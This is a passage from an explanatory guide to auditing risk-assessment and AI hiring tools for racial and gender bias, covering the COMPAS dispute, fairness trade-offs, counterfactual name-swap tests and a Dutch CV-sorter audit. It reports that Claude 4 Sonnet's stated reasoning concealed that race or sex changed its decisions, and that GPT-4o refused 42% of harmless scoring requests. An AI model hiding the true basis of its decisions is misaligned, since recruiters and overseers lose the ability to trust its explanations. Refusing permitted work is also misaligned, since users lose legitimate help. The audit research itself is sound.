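The only solution is $x=0$ and $y=1$, which means the tool gives a score of 0 to everyone who stays out of trouble and 1 to everyone else. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

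The proof applies to scores from any source, so a judge who wrote down a probability for each defendant would face the same conflict. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer either judges or software.

The theorem also does not justify every gap, however large, because a more accurate tool can have a smaller one. Suppose a high rating from such a tool meant a 90% chance of rearrest and a low rating 5%, again in both groups. The false positive rates would be 11% and 4%, and the false negative rates 5% and 12%. The remaining gaps would be far smaller than 60% against 14%. A vendor who cites the theorem should still have to show that a better model could not have narrowed the gap.

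### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument over these measures began in 2016 with ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, an investigation by a US non-profit newsroom. Broward County, Florida, used COMPAS mainly to help decide which defendants to release before trial. ProPublica's reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and looked for a new arrest within two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters counted any score of 5 or more, which the tool labels medium or high, as a flag. Their error analysis covered 7,214 people and gave these results for the two largest groups:

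| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Rearrested, among those flagged | 63% | 59% |
| Rearrested, among those rated low | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. The developer, Northpointe (later renamed Equivant), reanalysed the same data. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* states that the company "unequivocally rejects" the finding of racial bias. The company based its case on predictive parity (the 63% and 59% in the fourth row). The researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp also defended the tool, arguing that it was calibrated.

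Chouldechova found that both sides had measured correctly. COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race and had predictive parity at the cut-offs in dispute, but its error rates differed by race at every cut-off. Because 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants were rearrested, some difference in error rates was inevitable. Lowering the Black false positive rate to the white rate while keeping the predictive value at 59% would have meant missing about 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested.

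The racial gap remained when ProPublica's reporters raised the cut-off, which some critics had thought was too low. When they counted only scores of 8 or more as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk. Criminal records did not fully explain the gap. Among people with no rearrest, the odds of being flagged as high risk were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

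ProPublica's data also contained a mistake. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the dataset included too many people who were rearrested, which raised the overall two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake barely affects the false positive and false negative rates, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome, but it does affect predictive values. Combining ProPublica's overall error rates with the corrected base rate lowers the chance of rearrest after a flag from 61% to about 52%. An auditor testing calibration therefore needs a sample with the right share of rearrests.

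COMPAS was not calibrated by sex, a clearer failure that the argument about race overshadowed. In ProPublica's data, 61% of men rated high risk were rearrested within two years, compared with 48% of women with the same rating. A judge who read the rating the same way for both sexes would have overestimated women's risk. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

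In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reanalyzed ProPublica's data to try to isolate the effect of race. They reweighted or matched defendants so that Black and other defendants were alike in their other recorded characteristics. Black defendants' risk scores were still 12% to 19% higher. They conclude that race causes higher scores, but that goes further than the data allow, because COMPAS draws on a questionnaire and ProPublica's reporters had only scores and public records. Some of the remaining gap could come from answers that differ by race, which nobody outside the company could adjust for. Those answers might themselves be proxies for race, but checking would require the questionnaires.

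### Tests of other tools

Researchers at the Center for Court Innovation, a non-profit organisation, ran a test similar to the one of COMPAS in Broward County, using data on more than 175,000 people arrested in New York City in 2015. In *Beyond the Algorithm*, Picard, Watkins and colleagues built a points-based tool for the test, and no court used it. The tool scored people from 0 to 43 based on criminal history, current charge, age and sex, and sorted them into five risk categories.

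Over two years, police rearrested 43% of the Black defendants, 34% of the Hispanic defendants and 26% of the white defendants. In the highest risk category, the rates were almost identical at 72%, 71% and 70%, but in the middle category they were 39%, 33% and 26%. An auditor who checked only the highest category would therefore have overestimated how well the tool was calibrated.

Picard and colleagues then treated the top two categories as a flag for detention. Among people who were not rearrested, the tool flagged 23% of Black defendants, 17% of Hispanic defendants and 10% of white defendants. The pattern resembles Broward County's, although the tool, city and developer were all different. Such a pattern is to be expected from Chouldechova's equation wherever base rates differ this much.

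The judges' actual decisions produced a smaller gap. They detained 21% of the Black defendants who were not later rearrested, 19% of the Hispanic ones and 17% of the white ones. Following the tool strictly would have spared many white defendants needless detention but slightly increased it for Black defendants. The result depended heavily on what the court did with flagged defendants. In another simulation, the court detained people in the top two categories only if they were charged with domestic violence or a violent felony. Detention fell by about half, to 13% or 14% of each group, and most of the gap in false positives disappeared. Real judges often depart from such rules, so these figures show what the policy could do if everyone followed it.

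Validations of tools in use have mostly been narrower, testing how well a score ranks people. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A similar statistic for COMPAS in Broward County was 0.62 for both Black and white defendants, and Northpointe's own validation had put it at 0.67 and 0.69. A review of 11 studies of pretrial tools by Desmarais and colleagues, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that predictive validity was generally comparable across racial and ethnic groups, though three of the studies found it was lower for defendants of colour.

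This is only partly reassuring, because the New York tool ranked people about equally well in every group, with AUCs between 0.72 and 0.74, but still had a false positive rate more than twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that few validation studies report calibration, and that measuring error rates might have changed the review's conclusion.

Hamilton (2021), in *Investigating Algorithmic Risk and Race*, designed a broader test for the Public Safety Assessment, a nine-factor pretrial tool. The study covers more than 200,000 defendants in two places that used the tool, one in Illinois with a large Black majority and the other in Kentucky with a large white majority. It separately examines whether the tool places Black defendants in higher risk categories more often, whether its predictions are biased by race, and whether its accuracy and error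 rates differ by race. Comparing two such different populations helps distinguish local patterns from properties of the tool.

### Rearrest is not reoffending

All these tests use rearrest to measure reoffending, so uneven policing can distort them just as it distorts a model's training data. Suppose 500 people in each of the example's two groups commit a new offence, and police arrest all 500 in the first group but only 300 in the second. The tool still passes the calibration test, but the second group's false positive rate is wrong, because the 700 people counted as not reoffending include 200 who did but were never arrested.

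Many offenders escape arrest. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If the chance of getting caught differs by race, fairness tests based on arrests can mislead. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai add that the common objection to fairness adjustments, that they make a model less accurate, refers to accuracy at predicting arrests. A model that predicts arrests slightly less well may predict offending just as well or better. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge that no reliable data exist on who commits crimes. Without such data, an auditor cannot assume that groups offend at equal rates.

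One partial remedy is to choose an outcome that records capture more evenly. Arrests for violence probably track offending better than arrests for drug possession or minor theft, which depend more on where police patrol. Comparing groups this way still assumes that a violent offence is equally likely to lead to arrest whichever group the offender belongs to, so that arrest records understate violence by the same proportion in each group. That assumption could easily be wrong, because more than half of violent crimes go unsolved.

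Violent rearrests are also much rarer, so predictions of them are less precise. COMPAS has a separate score for violence, and ProPublica found that only 20% of the people it flagged went on to be arrested for a violent crime. On this score too, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly flagged.

Audits can also use missed hearings as the outcome. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi place more confidence in studies that do this, because courts record absences regardless of how heavily police patrol a defendant's neighbourhood. Missed hearings are also more relevant in some places. New York law, for example, has limited judges to considering the risk that a defendant will fail to appear. But a tool that predicts absences well may predict violence poorly, so a court concerned with both needs a separate score and audit for each.

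### Defendants who are never released

The data are also incomplete because jailed defendants cannot miss a hearing or commit an offence in the community. Auditors see these outcomes only for people judges released, and judges do not choose whom to release at random.

Suppose a tool rates 100 people as high risk in each of two groups, and 60 in each group would be rearrested if released. Judges release 50 from each group. In the first group, they choose no better than chance, and police rearrest 30 of the 50. In the second, they notice warning signs that the tool ignores and detain most of the riskiest people, so police rearrest 20 of the 50. An auditor who sees only the rearrest rates of those released, 60% and 40%, concludes that the tool overstates the second group's risk, even though a high-risk rating corresponds to the same 60% chance of rearrest in both groups.

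Counting detained people as "not rearrested" would make matters worse, because every flagged person in jail would count as a false positive. The New York study has a mild form of this problem because Picard and colleagues did not adjust for time in pretrial detention. Some people may have avoided rearrest partly because they spent some of the two years in jail.

The simplest correction assumes that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score. That ignores any information the judge had that the score did not include. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) developed an alternative that relies on differences between judges. In New York City, judges rotate through arraignment shifts, so which judge hears a case is largely random. Each judge therefore sees a similar mix of defendants, but some judges release many more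 than others.

Suppose one judge releases 70% of defendants, and 26% of those released miss a hearing or are arrested again before their case ends. A second judge releases 80%, and the figure is 29%. A third releases 90%, and it is 32%. Extending the line through these points to a release rate of 100% gives 35%, an estimate of the share of defendants who would miss a hearing or be arrested again if judges released everyone.

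Arnold and colleagues did this separately for Black and white defendants, using 595,186 cases heard by 268 judges from 2008 to 2013. They estimated that 40.0% of Black defendants and 33.8% of white defendants would miss a hearing or be rearrested if released. They then used these figures to compare release rates for defendants who posed the same risk. The release rate for white defendants was 6.8 percentage points higher overall and, by the most conservative estimate, 4.2 points higher at equal risk. An auditor of a risk score could repeat the extrapolation for flagged and unflagged defendants in each group, which would give error rates for all defendants rather than only those released.

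The method depends on several assumptions:

- Chance must decide which judge hears a case. Arnold and colleagues tested whether lenient judges received different kinds of defendants and found no significant pattern, though the result for Black defendants was fairly close to the usual threshold.
- Judges must affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining people. If the size of the bail also changed how people behaved after release, the estimates would be off. Nobody can test this fully, although Arnold and colleagues cite studies of similar courts that found no such effect.
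- The line must keep its shape beyond the most lenient judges in the data. Straight and curved lines gave similar answers in New York, where several judges released a high share of defendants. A county with three strict judges would have no such reassurance.

Even if all of this holds, the method estimates only the arrests and missed hearings that courts would have recorded. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could explain some of the difference in risk they estimate.

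### Choosing a measure and justifying it

Kleinberg and colleagues decline to say which of their conditions a court should give up. The answer depends on what happens to the people the tool flags. If a flag makes detention more likely, an auditor should probably put the false positive rate first, because it measures how often the tool flags people who would have stayed out of trouble. The false negative rate matters more when a flag brings help. Officers in the US federal courts, for example, use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment to plan supervision meant to reduce a person's risk, so someone wrongly rated low may miss out on support.

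Calibration is worth requiring in either case, since without it the same score would mean different things for different groups. But it is a weak guarantee. Scores would be perfectly calibrated if everyone in the example's first group received 50% and everyone in the second received 30%, even though they would not reflect any differences between individuals in the same group.

The false positive rate is also flawed because it changes with the mix of people arrested. Suppose police begin arresting more people in the first group for trivial offences. This adds 500 defendants whom the tool rates low, 100 of whom are later rearrested. The group's false positive rate falls from 60% to 33% without helping any of the original 1,000 defendants, because the 300 mistaken flags are now divided by 900 people who were not rearrested instead of 500.

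Comparing people with similar charges and records, as Chouldechova did, helps detect such effects. But it can also hide bias, because a long record may partly reflect heavier policing. Arnold and colleagues found that adjusting for such characteristics shrank their estimate of unequal treatment by 17%. An auditor should therefore report the gap with and without the adjustment.

The cut-off needs a justification too. If a court regards a missed offender as $c$ times as bad as a needless detention, it should flag anyone whose risk exceeds $1/(1+c)$. Chouldechova cites estimates of $c$ that range from 2.6 to more than 15. At 2.6, the cut-off is 28%, and the tool in the example would flag only the people rated high. At 15, it is about 6%, and the court would detain everybody, including those with an 80% chance of not offending. The court or the legislature should set the cut-off, and the auditor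 should test the tool at that level.

The follow-up period should also match the decision. Picard and colleagues tracked people for two years because longer periods make predictions more stable. However, only 36% of the people rearrested in that time were rearrested before their original case ended, and pretrial detention could not have prevented the other rearrests.

An auditor who chooses the outcome, period, cut-off and main measure before calculating the results cannot be accused of picking the measure that gives the preferred answer. Publishing all four counts for each group, as in the table for the worked example, also helps. ProPublica published these counts and released its data, so Northpointe and Chouldechova could test its conclusion.

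## Testing a hiring tool with altered and invented applications

Selection rates can show that a tool advances fewer women than men, but not why. The women who applied may have had less experience, or the tool may have marked them down for being women. For *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used 801 real applications for teaching jobs, obtained from a Texas school district through a public records request. They had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, rate each applicant from 1 to 5. If the district had advanced only people who scored 5, Black and Hispanic applicants would have been selected at higher rates than White applicants. With a cut-off of 4, White applicants would have had the highest rate, and with a cut-off of 3 the rates would have been almost equal. The researchers could not determine from these rates whether the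 model was biased or the applicants differed.

They therefore ran an altered-case test, which puts the same application through a tool twice, changing only a sign of group membership. Because the qualifications are identical, a consistent difference between the results must come from that sign. Social scientists have tested human employers this way for at least fifty years, in what they call "correspondence experiments". The method is much cheaper to use on software, which can rate thousands of applications without anyone having to mail them.

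### Running the test

The auditor starts with applications like those the employer receives, for jobs like those it advertises. Real applications are the closest match, but they contain details that would contradict the new identity the auditor gives the applicant. Gaebler and colleagues removed names, titles, pronouns, colleges and mentions of a husband or wife. They then made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two sexes. Each group had a list of twenty names, so the result did not depend on the associations of any one name.

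Next, the auditor checks that the tool picks up the sign. Gaebler and colleagues asked the models to state each applicant's race and sex, and the answers usually matched the intended group more than 90% of the time. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked four models to identify the applicant's race in a sample of them. The models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time and the White versions 8%. Otherwise, they usually said they could not tell.

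The auditor then runs every version with the employer's own job description, instructions and cut-off. Some applications should go through twice unchanged, because a language model can produce different results for the same request. In early trials, Gaebler and colleagues found that one applicant's rating varied by around half a point on the five-point scale even when the application was unchanged. Finally, the auditor compares the results pair by pair and repeats the test with other jobs and wordings of the instructions.

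In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, use language models to write both the original CVs and the altered versions. They make some of the invented candidates unqualified, because a tool could also discriminate by promoting unsuitable members of a favoured group. They also check a sample of altered CVs for accidental changes to the candidate's apparent qualifications, since a model told to change only a name may rewrite the work history too.

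Their worked example, which covers five jobs, 100 invented candidates and nine altered versions of each, is less convincing. One version turns a young man into an older woman with a disability, so a difference in her score could come from any of the three changes. The procedure also ranks the altered candidates in each set of versions only against one another. If a tool took ten points off every woman's score, the women's order among themselves would stay the same, and of the audit's nine measures, only the average change in score would reveal the penalty. Real men and women compete in one list, so an auditor should rank each altered candidate among unaltered ones.

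### What 500 pairs can show

Suppose an auditor runs 500 CVs through a tool, each once under name A and once under name B, with these results:

| | Advanced under name B | Rejected under name B |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced under name A | 150 | 40 |
| Rejected under name A | 20 | 290 |

In 440 pairs the name made no difference. The other 60 should split roughly evenly if the tool has no preference between the names. McNemar's test measures how far the split departs from that, where $b$ and $c$ are the numbers of pairs that advanced only under name A and only under name B:

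$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(40-20)^2}{60} = 6.7$$

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about one time in 100 (p ≈ 0.01). *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) uses a slightly more cautious formula that subtracts 1 from the difference before squaring it. That formula gives 6.0 here and leads to the same conclusion.

The impact ratio looks much milder. The tool advanced 190 of 500 CVs under name A (38%) and 170 under name B (34%), so the ratio is 0.89 and passes the four-fifths rule. The two results are compatible, because McNemar's test checks whether the name affects the tool's decisions, while the ratio measures the size of the net effect. But a ratio of 0.89 is more worrying here than it would be among real applicants, where it might reflect differences in experience. These CVs are identical apart from the name, so the name accounts for the whole gap,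 and about 400 of every 10,000 applicants with B-type names would lose their place because of it. Rejecting someone because of a name also looks more like disparate treatment than disparate impact, and the four-fifths rule is a guide only to disparate impact.

Keeping the pairs together matters because the ordinary z-test for selection rates treats the two sets of 500 as different people. That test gives a z of only 1.3, so an auditor who relied on it would have attributed the gap to chance.

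The 60 changed outcomes matter separately from the gap. If 40 CVs had advanced only under name A and 40 only under name B, the gap would be zero, yet 80 decisions would have changed with the name. Some or all of those changes could be random variation in the tool, so the auditor needs to compare them with the unchanged repeats.

### What tests of language models have found

*Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities* (2025), the published version of the Texas study, reports that the models slightly favoured women and non-White candidates. Its supplement lists 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. The gaps in hiring rates were a few percentage points and were largest at the highest cut-offs. Using GPT-3.5, Gaebler and colleagues reworded the instructions, left out the interview transcripts, replaced the district with a mostly White one in West Virginia, and told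 the model to follow EEOC guidelines. The pattern remained after all of these changes.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that bias depended heavily on what the request contained. Every request included an instruction not to discriminate. When it contained little else, the models recommended Black and White candidates for interview at nearly equal rates. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all showed a racial gap of 6 to 9 percentage points. Asking for reasoning before the answer removed the gap, but the gap returned when the instructions limited acceptance to the top 10% of candidates. Across the tests, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black over White candidates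 and women over men, even after Karvonen and Marks deleted the diversity-related phrases from Meta's description.

The models' explanations did not reveal this. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, and its stated reasoning never mentioned either. A recruiter reading those explanations would have seen only ordinary comments on the candidate's qualifications.

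Gao and colleagues ran the largest comparison of models. They built 24,024 pairs of candidates for about 6,000 entry-level US jobs, with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively White name in each pair, and asked 14 models for a one-word decision on each candidate. GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, advanced candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often. It advanced only the White candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443. For comparison, Keita and colleagues cite a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications in which distinctively Black names lowered human employers' contact rate by 2.1 percentage points.

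None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. After allowing for the number of models tested, seven favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and six showed no reliable gap. The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

Keita and colleagues got the opposite result for sex when they asked about pay. They had five models estimate salaries, each in the role of a regular recruiter and of a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male version of a CV, by between 0.98% and 2.82%. The name was only partly responsible, because the male versions also used words such as "decisive" where the female versions used words such as "empathetic". In a follow-up with 300 CVs and four models, they varied these words separately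 from the name, title and pronouns. The male-coded words raised the estimate in all eight combinations. The male name, title and pronouns raised it in four, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap.

An earlier study by Wilson and Caliskan found strong preferences for White and male names. According to Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds*, the tools favoured names common among White people 85% of the time and never favoured Black men's names. These figures show how often the tools favoured one group, not by how much, so they can't be compared with a gap of 2 or 3 percentage points in interview rates.

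### Why the studies disagree

Gao and colleagues think the main cause is the training that developers give a model after it has learned from large amounts of text, which is partly meant to remove prejudice. Gaebler and colleagues suspect the same, though neither group tested the explanation directly. It fits the later models' results, but the evidence for a reversal between generations comes from a single 2023 model, GPT-3.5, and the two groups got conflicting results for it. Gao and colleagues found that it preferred White and male names for entry-level jobs, while Gaebler and colleagues found that it preferred women and non-White applicants for teaching jobs. The groups may have used different versions of GPT-3.5, but they also used different jobs and application materials.

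Results also depend on what the model is asked to do. DeepSeek's V3.1 advanced women more often in Gao's test, while a DeepSeek model suggested higher salaries for men in Keita's. A single tool could do both, inviting more women to interview and then suggesting lower pay for them. Wilson and Caliskan tested another kind of software, models that convert CVs and job descriptions into lists of numbers and compare them.

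A name swap tests only the effect of the name, but other parts of an application can also indicate race or sex. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from CVs and added membership of a college's alumni network instead. Models favoured candidates linked to Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory. When Gaebler and colleagues hid names, pronouns and colleges, the impact ratios for real applicants barely changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict applicants' race and sex accurately from the remaining text.

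Testing a hiring tool by changing only the names in applications can miss gaps in how it scores different groups, as Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) found in *Invisible Filters*. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash score interview transcripts from 100 job seekers in the UK and 100 in India. The Indian transcripts received lower scores, even with names and places removed. But when the researchers changed the names in the Indian transcripts to suggest a different gender, caste or region, the scores did not change significantly. Differences in vocabulary and sentence structure explained part of the gap between the countries. The gap does not prove bias, because the Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23 from one university and many of the UK participants were older, so their answers may have differed in substance.

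Because so many factors influence bias, an employer has to test the version of the tool it uses, with its own instructions and jobs, and test again when any of these change. It cannot rely on general findings about whether language models are biased for or against a group. The newest model in these studies came out in April 2026.

### Choosing individual decisions to check

An altered-case test shows a pattern across many applications, but an employer may also want to know which recent rejections a person should review. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes ranking them by how much each applicant's score changes in a second scoring. Before that scoring, the method replaces the applicant's protected characteristics, and close proxies for them, with the favoured group's values. Reviewers start with the largest changes. In one example,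 an applicant scored 28.1 and was rejected, but would have scored 66.3 and advanced after the replacement.

Barach's test used two public datasets of real people, the US census records known as Adult and ProPublica's COMPAS data, rather than artificial data with planted harms. Neither dataset contains job applicants. In the census data, "advancing" meant earning more than $50,000. Barach also trained the scoring models and gave them race as a direct input (along with sex and age), which few vendors would do.

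On the census data, about 130 of 14,653 decisions (0.9%) were harmful by Barach's definition. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest changes would find 55% of the harmful ones, compared with 6% if reviewers picked cases by group membership. But finding 80% would mean reviewing 34% of all decisions, or nearly 5,000 cases.

These figures are less informative than they appear, because Barach counts a rejected person as harmed if re-scoring would change the rejection to an acceptance. The same calculation both ranks the cases and decides which ones count. An employer that had re-scored everyone would already know which 130 rejections changed and could send only those to a reviewer. The test also doesn't show whether any of the 130 was well qualified, and it doesn't catch bias in features that Barach treats as merit, such as education and hours worked. Reversing every decision that re-scoring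 changed raised the impact ratio for women only from 0.08 to 0.45. The method could still be a sensible way to use a reviewer's limited time, but nobody has yet shown that it finds unfairly rejected job applicants.

### The audit of a Dutch CV sorter

Most of these experiments used models that researchers had set up to imitate a hiring tool. Mohammadi, Sparla and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritize, Don't Decide*, audited a tool in use at AcademicTransfer, a Dutch platform for academic vacancies. Two of the five authors work there, so the audit was partly internal, but it found several embarrassing faults.

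The CV Priority Sorter suggests the order in which a hiring committee should read applications. It removes names and contact details, converts each CV and the job advertisement into lists of numbers, and scores the CVs by their similarity to the advertisement. Once a committee member has marked three CVs as relevant and three as irrelevant, the tool fits a small model to those choices and updates it after each further choice. It deletes the model when the session ends. It never trains on past hiring decisions, so it cannot pick up past bias from them.

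Using real applications would have required ethical approval, so Mohammadi and colleagues had a language model write 300 CVs for a real assistant professorship in computer science. They specified four levels of suitability, with 75 CVs at each, and counted the top two levels as relevant. In the first results, the tool correctly classified 95.7% of the CVs as relevant or irrelevant. A committee following its order would have found 95% of the relevant CVs after reading 49% of all the CVs, compared with 95% in an arbitrary order.

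Then they tried sorting the CVs by length. The language model had written more for stronger candidates, and the shortest CV in the top level had 5,263 characters, while the longest in any other level had 5,243. Sorting by length therefore put all 75 of the best candidates in the first 75 places. An earlier check had confirmed that the CVs weren't near-copies of one another, but it could not detect this pattern in their length. Any measure of how well the tool picked out the top candidates was worthless, because sorting by length would have done as well. Length was much worse at finding the last few relevant CVs, so the result for reading half the CVs was still somewhat useful.

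Mohammadi and colleagues generated a new set of CVs, each with a limit of 700 to 800 words. The correlation between length and suitability fell from 0.86 to 0.40, and the tool still came close to the best possible reading order after 24 labels. But counting how often a CV mentioned the publication venues named in the advertisement now sorted the candidates almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.93. The instructions had defined suitability partly by the number of publications in those venues, and the shared length limit made that signal more concentrated. Invented CVs have at least one advantage over the random numbers used in place of applicants in one New York audit, since a tool can respond to what the CVs contain. An auditor should sort invented CVs by a few crude features before trusting any result.

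The proportion of good candidates was also unrealistic, at half the pile. When Mohammadi and colleagues reduced it to 10%, the committee had to read 16% of the CVs to find 95% of the relevant ones. This was a smaller share than in the original pile, but it was 1.63 times the minimum possible, up from 1.06 times.

To test for bias, Mohammadi and colleagues replaced the name at the top of each CV with names from four sets that differed in apparent gender and ethnicity. Scores moved by about 0.6 points out of 100 on average, compared with 0.49 when only the phone number was changed as a control. No set of names moved more than one CV into or out of the top 75. Hiding universities and other affiliations, which the tool deliberately leaves in, moved scores by 0.96 points, and the effect could be larger with real universities because the ones in the test were fictitious. The name result suggests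 that any effect is small but does not show its direction, since an average of absolute changes is the same whether a group's scores all fall or half of them rise. The researchers did not report impact ratios.

The tool was also supposed to remove identifying details before scoring. It removed every email address but missed about one phone number in eight. A middle initial could make the name detector miss the whole name, as it would have with "Ada K. Lovelace". Fixing that fault raised the share of surnames removed from 92.3% to 96.6%, so about one in 30 was still missed.

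Two other faults affected the committee's work. A button that suggested which CV to label next chose those for which the tool's predictions were least certain, and most of these were irrelevant. With 120 labels, a committee using the button would have had to read 82% of the pile to find 95% of the relevant CVs, compared with 69% if it labelled CVs at random and 65% if it labelled none. The score for agreement between the tool and the reviewer was also misleading. It fell as the reviewer added labels, even though the ranking was no worse, because the tool compared increasingly confident predictions with fixed cut-offs.

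The audit led to two changes in the live product and several proposals:

- The name detector now copes with middle initials.
- The suggestion button now picks CVs from across the range of scores, and AcademicTransfer advises reviewers to label a couple of dozen and stop.
- Mohammadi and colleagues recommend adjusting the agreement score's cut-offs to each reviewer's labels, and showing when the tool is falling back on its initial similarity scores. They have not decided whether to replace the model that converts the CVs into numbers.

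No real applicants or committee members took part, and all the CVs were for one vacancy in one field. The relevance labels came from the instructions used to write the CVs, so the audit did not measure whether reviewers agree with one another, how long they take or whether they follow the suggested order. A pilot with anonymised past applications is planned, subject to ethical approval.

The missing evidence about committees matters because AcademicTransfer's justification for the tool depends on a person reading every CV. Mohammadi and colleagues place it at the mild end of the AI Act's high-risk class for that reason, and argue that at worst it can suggest a poor reading order, not reject anyone. Yet their main measure of success is how early a committee could stop reading and still have seen 95% of the relevant candidates. If a busy committee stops there, the tool has in effect rejected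 everyone ranked lower.

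## Correcting a model that fails the test

When a tool fails an audit, its developer can change the data the model learns from, the way it learns or the scores it produces. Most developers start with the data, because deleting a feature takes little work and is easy to explain to a client.

### Removing or redacting features

HireVue, a video-interview vendor, trains a model, checks the results against the four-fifths rule, removes the features that cause a violation, and retrains until the violation disappears, according to company documents that Sánchez-Monedero and colleagues examined. The company gives the example of slow speech, which might be typical of top performers in a technical support job but is also more common in men. HireVue's patent describes an additional check for proxies, which are features that reveal membership in a protected group. A program sorts applicants into clusters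 by their features, without access to anyone's race or sex. If the clusters match protected groups, the developer looks for the features responsible.

Deleting a feature also removes any information it carried about how well applicants would do the job. If slow speakers are better at helping confused customers, an employer that deletes speaking speed from its model will choose worse support staff.

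A language model has no list of features to prune, so employers redact the CV instead. This works well when the name is the only clue to the candidate's gender. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), five models scored 60 Japanese-format CVs under 12 male and 12 female names. The female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, and software that blanked out the names removed nearly all of that difference. This result was close to inevitable because the CVs were otherwise identical. But GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests with redacted names, apparently because they triggered its content filter.

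CVs without names can still contain clues to ethnicity and sex. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 nameless CVs for jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with four ethnic groups and two sexes. Language models identified the intended ethnicity almost perfectly. Removing the languages cut one model's score from 0.97 to 0.13, where 1 is perfect. Across 18 models, CVs with clues associated with Chinese and Caucasian men tended to do best. Tan and colleagues chose stereotypical clues on purpose, so ordinary CVs probably reveal less. An employer that deleted languages to hide ethnicity would also lose information about a real qualification for many jobs.

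In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) measured how much information about gender remains in real documents after redaction. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, including essays, transcripts and reference letters. A simple model could predict an applicant's gender from the text with an AUC of 99.6%. After the researchers neutralised names, pronouns and other gendered words, the AUC was still 81%.

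Removing information can even create bias. Suppose admissions officers favor applicants who have done public service, and more women than men have done it. A model trained on their decisions, but with no direct record of public service, will give higher scores to applications with feminine wording. Isley and colleagues suggest that the same effect, with the sexes reversed, could explain the bias in Amazon's abandoned CV tool, which most accounts blame on biased hiring records.

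### Changing the label

If the recorded outcome is biased, deleting features treats the wrong problem. Isley and colleagues showed how the bias gets through by adding a known amount of it to real admissions scores, which run from 4 to 20. They raised men's scores by an average of $b$ points, lowered women's by the same amount, and trained a model on the result. They then compared the model's predictions for male and female versions of the same application. The average difference should be:

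$$\text{bias} = \text{bias}_0 + 2b \times \Delta$$

Here $\text{bias}_0$ is the difference when the model learns from the original scores, and $\Delta$ is how much switching versions changes the apparent probability that the applicant is male. Text embeddings are lists of numbers that software uses to represent documents. With ordinary embeddings, $\Delta$ was 0.91 and $\text{bias}_0$ was −0.64, a slight preference for women. If $b$ is 1, the model favours men by −0.64 + 1.82, or about 1.2 points. When $b$ reached 2.5, almost no women remained in the top 20%.

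The direct remedy is to train the model on a better label. An employer could replace "was hired" with the score graders gave a work sample without knowing who wrote it. A court could replace "any rearrest" with "missed a hearing", if that is the risk it cares about. New labels take time to collect, though.

Where no better label exists, Isley and colleagues propose restricting what the model can learn from. With admissions staff, they drew up 396 relevant criteria, had OpenAI's GPT-5 models score every application on them, and trained the admissions model on those scores alone. The model showed virtually no bias at any value of $b$, and it chose a stronger class with more women than the alternatives did. But when the researchers biased the label towards economics, business and engineering graduates, the model learned to reward those degrees because they were among the criteria, and the quality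 of the class fell. The results also come from a single programme and rely on artificial bias.

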